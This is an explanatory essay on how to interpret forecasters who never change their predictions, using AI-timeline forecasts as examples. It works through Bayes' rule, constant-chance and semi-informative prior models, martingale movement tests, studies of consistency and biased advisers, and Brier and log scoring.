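# The Information Value of Forecasters Who Never Update Their Position

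## What does it mean for a forecaster never to update?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% that a person assigns to a statement about the future, such as "a machine will pass this test before 2030". The statement must be precise enough to check later, and forecasters say that the question resolves when its answer becomes known. People who study the same question give different numbers, so the organisers of surveys and forecasting tournaments often pool them into one, usually by taking the mean or the median. If three people give 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30% and the median is 20%.

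Pooled forecasts about AI depend heavily on who is in the pool. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* used answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. The estimate was 2060 for superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and 2046 for experts. Both uncertainty ranges spanned most of a century.

An update is a change in a stated probability or date after new information. A non-updater is a forecaster whose stated view does not change while others are observing it. In AI forecasting, the best-known non-updaters are persistent skeptics, who always expect less or later progress than most forecasters, and persistent boosters, who always expect more or sooner. Both labels depend on the comparison group. For example, someone who gave a date of 2046 in 2022 matched the tournament's experts but was 14 years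 earlier than its superforecasters.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard account of how much a forecast should move is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The odds before a piece of evidence are the prior odds, and the odds after it are the posterior odds. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

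The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the claim that a company will release a product by June. The company then opens a waiting list. The forecaster thinks a company on course for a June release is six times as likely to do that as a company that is not, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

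Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the event will happen has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the forecast unchanged, so an unchanged forecast is not in itself an error. But the passing of time is also evidence. If a forecaster expects an event and a year passes without it, that outcome was more probable if the event is far off than if it is near.

### Four senses of not updating

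"Never updates" can describe four different habits.

A forecaster can keep the same probability for a fixed date. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg still gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. By this he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Fortune (2025) reported that 2028 had been his median forecast "for decades".

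A forecaster can keep the same arrival date with no probability attached, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil has done with 2029.

A forecaster can also keep predicting an event the same number of years away, so that the predicted date moves later as time passes. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, said that AI would be smarter than every human within five years (Fortune, 2024). *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported the same forecast 27 months later. Musk's nearer forecast also moved. In 2024 he expected AGI "next year", and by the end of 2025 he expected it perhaps in 2026 (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026*, 2025). In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level "by the end of next year". *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) treats this as the 2024 forecast with 2027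 in place of 2025, which is broadly fair, although the wording of the milestone changed each time. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent AI skeptic, offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both occasions and got no answer.

Skeptics also keep their forecasts a fixed number of years away. In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of a Kurzweil book because he thought it already contained the analysis he needed. The republished version, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The subtitle is a joke about receding dates, and Quiggin may not have a date in mind.

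The evidence that forecasts often stay a fixed distance ahead comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 by non-experts, and 15 older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One common explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes a predictor's work sound relevant but can't be refuted during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert cluster weak evidence of a preference for such dates. The data also combine predictions made by many people at different times, so they show that the field's typical answer stayed at the same distance, but not that any one person's did.

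The remaining habit is to take the same side of other forecasters on every new question. This lean is constant if its direction and size stay steady across many questions. Comparing someone with other forecasters shows which way they lean, but only outcomes can show whether the lean is a bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had expected slower progress than occurred. Experts had too, but by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July.

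Todd's comparison supports the view that forecasters lean in one direction on AI capabilities and revenue, but not on everything. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The capability questions are not independent tests either, because progress sped up after 2024 and that one trend was enough to push all of those answers in the same direction. Still, whoever pools the forecasts can correct for a lean that really is constant.

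### Ten years in which nothing happens

These habits conflict, as a simple model shows. Suppose a forecaster believes that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already, and that the median wait is 20 years. The probability that it has not arrived after *t* years is then 2^(−*t*/20). In 2025, this forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2045.

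Suppose the event has not happened by 2035 and the forecaster still uses the same model. Because 2045 is now only ten years away, the probability of arrival by 2045 has fallen 21 points, to 1 − 2^(−10/20), or 29%. The median wait is still 20 years, so the median date has moved from 2045 to 2055.

A forecaster who in 2025 gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2045, and in 2035 still says 50%, has substantially changed their belief about how likely the event is each year. Assuming the chance is the same every year, the first forecast implies a yearly chance of 3.4% and the second implies 6.7%. Had the forecaster kept the original yearly chance, the 2035 forecast would have been 29%. Moving from 29% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If the forecaster goes on saying 50% by 2045, the implied yearly chance reaches 13% in 2040 and 50% in 2044.

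A forecaster who expects the event at all cannot keep every part of the forecast fixed, because holding the median date still changes the probability for every other date. With a median of 2045, the model's probability of arrival by 2050 is 58% for a forecast made in 2025 and 65% for one made in 2035.

Legg's record is a real example of this. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He then worked out a full distribution, which peaked at 2025, had a mean of 2028, and put 90% confidence on a date between 2018 and 2036. He explained that he had not become more pessimistic and had only quantified his beliefs more carefully, so his headline date moved three years without a change in his belief.

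Legg's later steadiness is the opposite case. A log-normal curve, which has a longer tail on the late side, can match the peak and mean he gave in 2009. It puts a little over 40% of the probability before the end of 2025. Given that AGI did not arrive in those years, the curve implies about a 24% chance of arrival by the start of 2028 and about 34% by the end of that year. To say 50% by 2028 in December 2025, Legg needed evidence since 2009 with a combined likelihood ratio between two and three, which is modest for sixteen years in which AI advanced as it did. He may also be answering an easier question, because "minimal AGI" could be a lower bar than the "roughly human level AGI" of 2009.

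The constant-chance model leaves out one thing that matters. A real forecaster does not know the yearly chance, and every empty year is a reason to think it lower. Tom Davidson built a model of AI timelines on this point in a 2021 report, which Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains. Each year is a trial that succeeds with some unknown constant probability. The forecaster chooses a chance of success for the first trial, *f*, and a number of "virtual successes", *v*, which expresses how firmly the forecaster holds that starting value. After *n* failed trials, the chance for the next one is

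*v* / (*v*/*f* + *n*)

Suppose two forecasters both start with a 1 in 100 chance of success and then see a hundred years of failure. The first, who starts with one virtual success, lowers the chance to 1 in 200, while the second, who starts with ten, lowers it only to 1 in 110. Both follow Bayes' rule on the same evidence, but the second barely moves because they began more confident about how hard the problem is. The starting chance, *f*, matters just as much. If *f* is 50%, as in Laplace's rule for events that have never happened, the early estimates become absurd, and Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's report, calls that value "implausibly high".

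With one virtual success and a first-year chance of 1 in 21, this model also gives a 50% chance of the event by 2045 when it starts in 2025. If the event hasn't happened after ten years, the chance by 2045 falls to 25%, and the median wait grows from 20 years to 30.

| What the forecaster keeps from 2025 to 2035 | Chance of arrival by 2045, stated in 2035 | Median date, stated in 2035 | Yearly chance in 2025 and in 2035 |
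|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly chance | 29% | 2055 | 3.4%, then 3.4% |
| The median date | 50% | 2045 | 3.4%, then 6.7% |
| One rule for learning an unknown yearly chance | 25% | 2065 | 4.8%, then 3.2% |

Always saying "20 years away" is reasonable for a forecaster who is certain of the yearly chance and has seen no other evidence. A forecaster who is unsure of that chance should lengthen the estimated wait as years pass without the event. If the estimate stays the same for decades, the forecaster is either very confident in one rate or has been receiving encouraging news at about the pace needed to offset the years without the event.

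The same arithmetic applies to short forecasts. Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than any one human would "probably" exist around the end of 2025, some 20 months away. If "probably" meant 50%, a constant-chance model gives a 37% probability that no such AI would have arrived by the end of August 2026, when he renewed the forecast. For someone with a 20-year median, that probability was 92%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5 in favour of the slower view, which is weak evidence. If "probably" meant 80%, the ratio is between 9 and 10, but an observer can't tell from the word which probability he meant.

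The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson tried calendar years, 1% increases in total research effort, and 1% increases in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. These gave central estimates of 4%, 8% and 15%, respectively, for AGI by 2036. Someone who holds the chance per unit of computing power fixed will state a higher yearly chance whenever spending on computing accelerates, with no change in the underlying model. Davidson pointed out that all three versions ignore direct evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. An unchanged model implies the 29% above, but a forecaster who has watched the systems improve may have good reason to reject that figure.

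### Why forecasts drift in a predictable direction

A forecaster who assumes a fixed yearly chance of an event, and in 2025 puts the chance of it happening by 2045 at 50%, knows that this forecast will almost certainly be lower next year. This looks like a violation of Bayes' rule, because it seems that anyone who can foresee lowering a forecast should lower it now.

Bayes' rule requires today's probability to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is. Rises and falls need not be equally likely. In the example, there is a 3.4% chance that the event happens within the year and the forecast rises to 100%, and a 96.6% chance that it does not happen and the forecast falls to 48.2%. The weighted average is 50%, which is today's forecast. The forecaster expects many small falls and allows for one rare, very large rise. Forecasts for questions of the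 form "will this happen by that date?" usually behave like this.

A forecast can also move steadily in one direction without a deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and is waiting for a test that comes out positive 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The test has a 62% chance of coming out positive, which would raise the forecast to 90%. A negative result would lower it to 63%. The average is still 80%, but a rise is more likely than a fall, because someone who thinks a claim is probably true should expect most of the coming evidence to favour it. A long run of such evidence raises the forecast step by step, and an observer may mistake this for reacting too slowly, which produces the same pattern. Telling the two apart requires checking, over many resolved questions, whether the events that the forecaster put at 80% happened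 about 80% of the time.

When a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, an unchanged forecast needs more explanation than a falling one. A forecast that stays at 50% as the deadline approaches can be correct only if news favoring the event has kept offsetting the lost time. Conversely, a forecaster who keeps the same lean relative to others may have to change their number. If the typical forecast rises from 30% to 50%, a skeptic who always stays ten points below it moves from 20% to 40%. A forecaster who stays at 40% throughout starts above the typical forecast and ends below it, and so changes from a booster to a skeptic without changing their number.

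The organiser of a pool often sees only a figure and the date it was entered, not the reasoning. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster entered a 50% chance of arrival by 2045, and the entry still reads 50% in 2035. She may have followed the field closely and found that progress offset the shorter time remaining, so 50% is a current forecast based on ten years of evidence. She may have forgotten the question, in which case the entry is ten years old and her own model, if it was the one above, would now give 29%. Or she may have read all the news and given every item a likelihood ratio of 1. The number is the same in each case, so whoever combines the forecasts has to decide whether she is well informed, inattentive or closed to evidence.

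## What can an unchanged forecast tell an observer?

Bayes' rule implies a limit on how much a forecast should move before its question resolves, and an observer who sees only a forecaster's numbers can check them against that limit. The check works badly on people who never change their minds, though it works well on people who change them too often.

### The movement test

A forecast that follows Bayes' rule is a martingale, meaning that its value today equals the average of its possible values tomorrow. If a forecaster expected next month's evidence to move her from 30% to 40% on average, she would already have reason to believe 40% and should forecast it now.

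Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test. They measure a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty at any moment as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule and understands how the news arises, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

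The proof uses the fact that when a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, its movement minus its fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). The forecaster already knows *p*, and the martingale property makes *p* − *q* zero on average, so the product is also zero on average.

Augenblick and Rabin give an example with two fair coins and an onlooker who forecasts the chance that both land heads. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her forecast, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

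Suppose a forecaster enters 10% on the first day and leaves it there until the question resolves. Her forecast moves once, at the end, either up to 100% (a squared change of 0.81) or down to 0% (0.01). If such events happen one time in ten, her expected movement is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Her starting uncertainty was 0.1 × 0.9, also 0.09, so she passes the test. A colleague who starts at 10% and follows the news every day has the same expected movement, spread over many small changes.

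For a forecaster who never updates, the movement test only checks calibration. If the events she puts at 10% happen 20% of the time, her average movement is 0.17 against an expected 0.09, and over enough questions she fails. Someone who answers 50% to everything always passes, because either outcome gives a squared change of 0.25, exactly the expected amount. An unchanged forecast on an open question also passes, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero. Long-range questions about AI can stay open for decades.

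Augenblick and Rabin also prove that an observer can reject the idea that a forecaster follows Bayes' rule if a single series of forecasts moves too much, but never if it moves very little. A forecaster who follows the rule and starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25, so the chance of a total above 5 is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin tighten the cutoff from 5 to 2.69 and think the true figure is near 1.31.

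Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the next 100 days, and he has a 50% chance of avoiding one. If he avoids one, a perfect forecaster's probability that he wins rises from 50% to 100% in daily steps of less than a percentage point. The total movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is about 0.003. It would be smaller if the same 50% risk were spread over more days.

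Showing that a forecaster moves too little requires many questions. For 20 independent questions that start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's bounds give no minimum for total movement. For 200 questions, the expected total movement is 50, and it should lie between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability. A more powerful version of the test, which pools individual changes, also often misses mild cases. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who underreact to news, treating a likelihood ratio of 3 as if it were about 2.5. The test detected them 13% of the time with ten questions and 63% with a hundred.

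A forecaster who misses or ignores a piece of news also passes the test, because her forecasts look like those a careful person would make if the news had never appeared. Augenblick and Rabin see some merit in this, since a reasonable person can miss a signal, though perhaps not "glaring evidence".

The martingale test assumes that forecasters are right about how often each kind of news arrives. *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021) shows that without this assumption, almost any pattern of beliefs fits Bayes' rule. In one example, everyone starts at 50%, then a quarter of people move to 80% and the rest move to 100%. These beliefs still fit Bayes' rule if everyone saw a 44% chance of news that would have taken them to zero, and that news never came. The only general restriction left is that a person who gives an event zero probability must keep it at zero.

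A forecaster who never updates could very probably be obeying Bayes' rule, so whether she does is the wrong question to try to settle from her numbers. The important question is whether she has a good idea of which events count as evidence, and an observer needs to know her reasons to answer it.

### Reasons for staying put

A forecast may stay unchanged because the forecaster has seen no diagnostic news, meaning news with a likelihood ratio far from 1. For instance, a skeptic may believe that current methods will stall short of human-level AI. If she thinks this year's exam scores would have risen just as much whether or not those methods eventually stall, the scores give her no reason to change her forecast. Her forecast is then only as good as that judgement.

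She may also have expected the news. Suppose she gave human-level AI by 2035 a 10% chance, and gave AI models a 95% chance of passing a certain mathematics test this year. If the models pass, her forecast can rise to at most about 10.5%, because the probability that they pass and human-level AI also arrives by 2035 can't exceed 10%, and 10% divided by 95% is about 10.5%. A failure could have moved her forecast much further. This defence is strong only if she recorded the 95% beforehand, since it is easy to claim afterwards that one expected a result.

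A well-supported prior has a similar effect. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and ten heads in a row raise that only to 50.5%. Someone who knows nothing about the coin also starts at 50%, but under Laplace's rule ten heads raise that to 92%. The virtual successes in Davidson's model of AI timelines work in the same way. A skeptic who relies on decades of failed AI predictions is claiming to be in the position of the person who saw 1,000 tosses, but a research field may change in ways that a coin's bias does not.

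A forecast can also stay unchanged for bad reasons. A prior of 0% or 100% can't move, because the odds are zero or infinite and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio doesn't change them. A prior very close to zero can look just as fixed. A forecaster at 0.01% who sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves to 0.1%. Both figures appear as 0% in a survey that rounds to whole numbers, so observers can't tell that she updated correctly.

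Inattention also leaves forecasts unchanged, and it is probably the most common cause in surveys and tournaments where a forecast stands until the forecaster edits it. An observer can often detect inattention by checking when the forecaster last logged in or confirmed the forecast.

### Consistency and reputation

People may also stick to a position because others think better of them for it. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, tested this with students in Bonn. Sixty-four students estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Another 32 students then each chose one of two estimators for a further task and earned more if that person did well. They knew only how far apart each candidate's two estimates were, and three quarters chose the candidate with the smaller gap.

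The estimators knew in advance that someone would be choosing among them, and their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a group of 72 students who did the same task with nobody choosing. In the comparison group, students with smaller gaps were also more accurate, so consistency was a sign of skill. This link disappeared among the students who wanted to be chosen. Sixty-four people are too few to rule out a weak link, but it makes sense that a signal loses its value once everyone has a reason to fake it. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) likewise reports that consistency goes with skill, that other people value it, and that this leads people to act consistently.

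A columnist, executive or researcher with a public position on AI is like the competing students. An anonymous forecaster with nothing to gain from consistency is more like the comparison group, so an observer can learn more from her unchanged forecast.

In another of their experiments, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. About half first gave the experimenter an estimate. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average had been 2,615, and gave a final answer. For 23 of the 28 students who had given a first estimate, 2,615 was closer to the truth than that estimate, but their final answers were on average about 510 peas further from the truth than those of the other students. The groups were small and the task was artificial, but the groups differed only in whether the students had stated an estimate to one other person, and forecasters on AI have often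 stated theirs to thousands.

Career concerns could make this reluctance grow over time. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who invests in a project over several periods and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates new information, because abler managers have better information and act on it more boldly. Later the manager becomes unwilling to change course, because doing so would suggest that the early information was poor. The result is theoretical, but it would apply equally to an AI skeptic and an AI booster who each became known for a bold early prediction.

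Li (2003), in *Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems*, shows that consistency can be a sign of low ability. In Li's model, an employer receives two reports from an adviser, whose information improves between them. If able advisers' information improves faster, a change of mind can signal ability. Mediocre advisers repeat their first report more often because they are less confident that their newer information is better. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, by contrast, consistency signals high ability because able people know the right answer from the start and have nothing to correct.

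AI forecasting fits Li's assumptions better. Nobody knew the answer in 2015, and there is much more evidence now, so an observer has little reason to treat a forecast that hasn't changed in a decade as a sign of expertise. Li also finds that an employer can sometimes do better by asking only for a final report, because the adviser then has no earlier statement to defend. However, the employer loses whatever the sequence of reports would have revealed.

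### What a recantation is worth

Suppose an observer wants to learn about the pace of AI progress from a skeptic's public statements. To recant here means to say publicly that she had expected too little progress. The observer needs to estimate how likely the skeptic is to recant if progress is fast, and how likely if it is slow.

Suppose the observer thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that the skeptic would recant with probability 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.05 if it is slow. A recantation has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the observer's probability of fast progress from 50% to 92%. Continued skepticism has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, and lowers it to 30%. Weighted by the 32.5% chance of a recantation and the 67.5% chance of continued skepticism, the two results average to 50%, as the martingale property requires of the observer's forecast.

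Information theory measures the value of such a signal in bits. One bit is what an observer learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether progress is fast. Hearing from the skeptic reduces this to 0.72 bits on average, so her statement is worth about 0.28 bits.

| Skeptic | Chance of recanting if progress is fast | Chance of recanting if progress is slow | Probability of fast progress after a recantation | Probability of fast progress after continued skepticism | Value of the signal |
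|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% | 0.28 bits |
| Reluctant | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% | 0.03 bits |
| Fickle | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Non-updater | 0% | 0% | No recantation occurs | 50% | 0 |

The non-updater would make the same statement whether progress was fast or slow, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing from it. The fickle skeptic's statements are equally uninformative because she changes her mind for reasons unrelated to AI. A recantation from the reluctant skeptic is nearly as strong evidence as one from the responsive skeptic, but the reluctant skeptic recants so rarely that her statements provide little information on average.

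The same arithmetic applies to boosters. Suppose a booster would concede with probability 0.6 under slow progress and 0.05 under fast progress. If an observer initially considers slow and fast progress equally likely, a concession raises the probability of slow progress to 92%, while continued enthusiasm raises the probability of fast progress to 70%. Continued enthusiasm from a booster who would never concede gives the observer no information about the speed of progress.

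A non-updater's original judgement may still be informative. Suppose a skeptic studied the field carefully ten years ago, and people with her training are 1.5 times as likely to become skeptics if progress will be slow as if it will be fast. An observer who starts from even odds should raise the probability of slow progress to 60% on learning her view, and should make this update only once. Counting her view as fresh evidence in each of five yearly surveys would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and give 88%. This mistake is easy to make when the same person answers every round of a survey.

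An observer can also evaluate her arguments. If she says that a test question leaked into an AI model's training data, for example, the observer can check that directly, even if nothing could have changed her mind.

### Advisers with a known lean

Political scientists and economists have studied a similar problem, in which a leader takes advice from people with known biases. In a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, Randall Calvert argued that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker should seek out biased advice even if it is no cheaper than other advice and has no value in itself.

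A skeptical adviser's recommendation can sometimes change a decision that a neutral adviser's can't. Suppose a minister gives fast AI progress a 30% chance and will fund an expensive programme only if that rises above 70%. A neutral adviser recommends the programme in 80% of the cases where progress is fast and 30% of those where it is slow. Her recommendation raises the minister's estimate to 53%, which isn't enough. A skeptical adviser with similar evidence sets a higher bar, and recommends the programme in 40% of the fast cases and 4% of the slow ones. His recommendation raises the estimate to 81%, so the minister funds the programme.

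The minister learns less when the skeptic says no than when the neutral adviser does. The probability of fast progress falls from 30% to 21% after a no from the skeptic, but to 11% after one from the neutral adviser.

*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader about the harm a proposal would do in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

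Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, describes the drawback of choosing advisers this way. People with strong priors prefer like-minded advisers because only a recommendation against the adviser's own lean is strong enough to change their decision. But such an adviser usually agrees with them. In the example above, the minister hears "no" from the skeptic 85% of the time, and each "no" lowers a probability that was already low. Suen finds that this can polarise opinion and, if information is costly, can make the resulting bias permanent.

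These results concern advisers who give coarse advice, such as yes or no. A forecaster who states a probability shows directly how strong her evidence is, so an observer who knows her lean can correct for it and has less need of a biased adviser. The theory is a better fit for public commentary on AI, where people mostly say that they are for or against a claim.

The theory also requires that evidence can change the adviser's recommendation. The skeptical adviser in the example is useful because he recommends the programme ten times as often when progress is fast as when it is slow. If he never recommended it, the minister would learn nothing from him. An adviser with a persistent lean and one who refuses to update can give the same advice for years, but only the first can ever give different advice.

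Advisers may also slant their advice to get the outcome they want. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better-informed but biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may drop the loyal one, because doing so keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser.

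There is evidence from elections that people give more weight to statements that go against the source's usual position. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that a newspaper's endorsement made its readers more likely to support the candidate, but left-leaning papers that endorsed a Democrat had less influence than neutral or right-leaning papers that did so. Likewise, right-leaning papers that endorsed a Republican had less influence than neutral or left-leaning ones.

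The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008) reports that expected endorsements shifted voter preference by less than 1 percent, and surprising ones by up to 3 percent. The data came from surveys during the 2000 and 2004 campaigns that asked people which newspaper they read and how they planned to vote. The effects are small, and the figures measure persuasion, so they can't show that surprising endorsements picked better candidates. They suggest that ordinary readers discount a predictable source roughly as the theory recommends.

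### How readily would the person have moved?

All of this depends on how likely the skeptic was to change her mind, which an observer can only estimate. The estimate matters much more for interpreting an unchanged forecast than a reversal.

Suppose the observer thinks a skeptic is equally likely to be the responsive type in the table or a non-updater, and that her type is unrelated to the pace of AI progress. If she recants, she must be responsive, so the probability of fast progress still rises to 92%. If she doesn't, it falls only to 42%, compared with 30% if the observer knew she was responsive. Her unchanged forecast also raises the probability that she is a non-updater from 50% to 60%. If the observer then learns from other evidence that progress was fast, that probability rises to 71%.

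A recantation is weaker evidence if the skeptic might have recanted even under slow progress. People change sides because their colleagues have, because a new job makes the old view awkward, or because heavy publicity wears them down. If these pressures raise the chance of recanting under slow progress from 5% to 20%, the likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 3, and a recantation raises the observer's probability only to 75%.

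The observer may also have seen the same news as the skeptic. Suppose the news has already raised the observer's probability of fast progress to 85%, and that, given this news, the skeptic would recant with probability 0.7 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is slow. Her recantation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 and raises the observer's probability to 91%. Using the original ratio of 12 would count the news twice and raise it to 99%. A recantation is stronger evidence when the skeptic knows something the observer doesn't, such as unpublished results.

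A forecaster's past behaviour gives some idea of how readily she changes her forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin found in tournament data that people who moved their forecasts too much in one half of a year tended to do so in the other. But someone who readily updates her forecasts about elections may still be slow to update them about AI, especially if she has built a career on one view of it.

An unchanged forecast is more informative if the skeptic has named in advance a result that would change her mind. Suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to be responsive or a non-updater, and that a responsive skeptic would change her forecast nine times out of ten after seeing the named result. If that result arrives and her forecast doesn't change, the probability that she is a non-updater rises from 50% to 91%.

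## How do proper scoring rules treat a forecast that never moves?

A fixed forecast may not show whether the forecaster is well informed or closed to evidence, but an observer can score her once her questions resolve. Forecasting sites use proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score for stating their true beliefs. These rules don't penalize a forecast for staying the same. It scores worse than a revised forecast only when the revised one would have been closer to the outcome.

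### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, adds the squared gap for "no" to the one for "yes", which doubles every score, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

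The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. Higher is better, and a perfect score is 0.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, writes her expected Brier score as

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

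She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *q* = *p*, so she does best by stating her belief. Under the log score, her expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*, so she again does best by stating her belief.

Some plausible rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of another large forecasting site, describes a rule that awards the probability given to the correct answer. Someone who honestly gives a 17% chance of rolling a six averages 0.72 under this rule, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

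The Brier and log scores differ most on extreme forecasts. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening. One skeptic always says 1%, and another always says 0.1%. Their expected Brier scores differ by less than 0.0003, but their expected log scores differ by 0.037. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, which she can offset on other questions, but her log score is minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. A difference in total log scores is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so Bayesian pooling methods can use these scores as weights.

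### Where a fixed forecast loses points

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that an average Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, an observer groups the questions by the forecaster's stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all questions. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and the share of all events that happened, averaged the same way, so it is high for someone who separates the events that happen from those that don't. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of all events that happened, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

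Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve yes, which makes the uncertainty term of the Brier score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecaster who says 20% on every question has no calibration error and no resolution, so she scores exactly 0.16. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call such a person a base rate judge. A forecaster who says 5% on every question scores 0.1825, because his calibration error adds 0.15², or 0.0225. One who says 35% on every question is equally far from the base rate and gets the same score.

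Another forecaster says 60% on 30 of the questions, 18 of which resolve yes, and 3% on the other 70, two of which do. She has almost no calibration error and a resolution of 0.069, so she scores about 0.091.

| What the forecaster says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| 5% on everything | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1825 | −0.64 |
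| 35% on everything | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1825 | −0.55 |
| 60% on 30 questions, 3% on 70 | Almost 0 | 0.069 | 0.091 | −0.29 |
| 40% on the same 30, 1% on the 70 | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.104 | −0.33 |
| 80% on the same 30, 5% on the 70 | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.104 | −0.33 |

A forecaster who gives every question the same probability has no resolution. The best she can do is match the overall share of events that occur, and an observer who already knows that share learns nothing from her forecasts.

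The forecaster who says 60% and 3% may have entered all her numbers on the day the questions opened and never changed them. Her score would be the same, because the calculation takes one forecast per question and ignores the date. By not updating, she loses extra resolution. Suppose a colleague starts with the same numbers and follows the news, which lets him divide her 30 likelier questions into 20 at 85%, of which 17 resolve yes, and ten at 10%, of which one does. His score falls to 0.054. Following the news improved it by 0.037, about half of what she gained over the base rate judge by telling the questions apart at the start.

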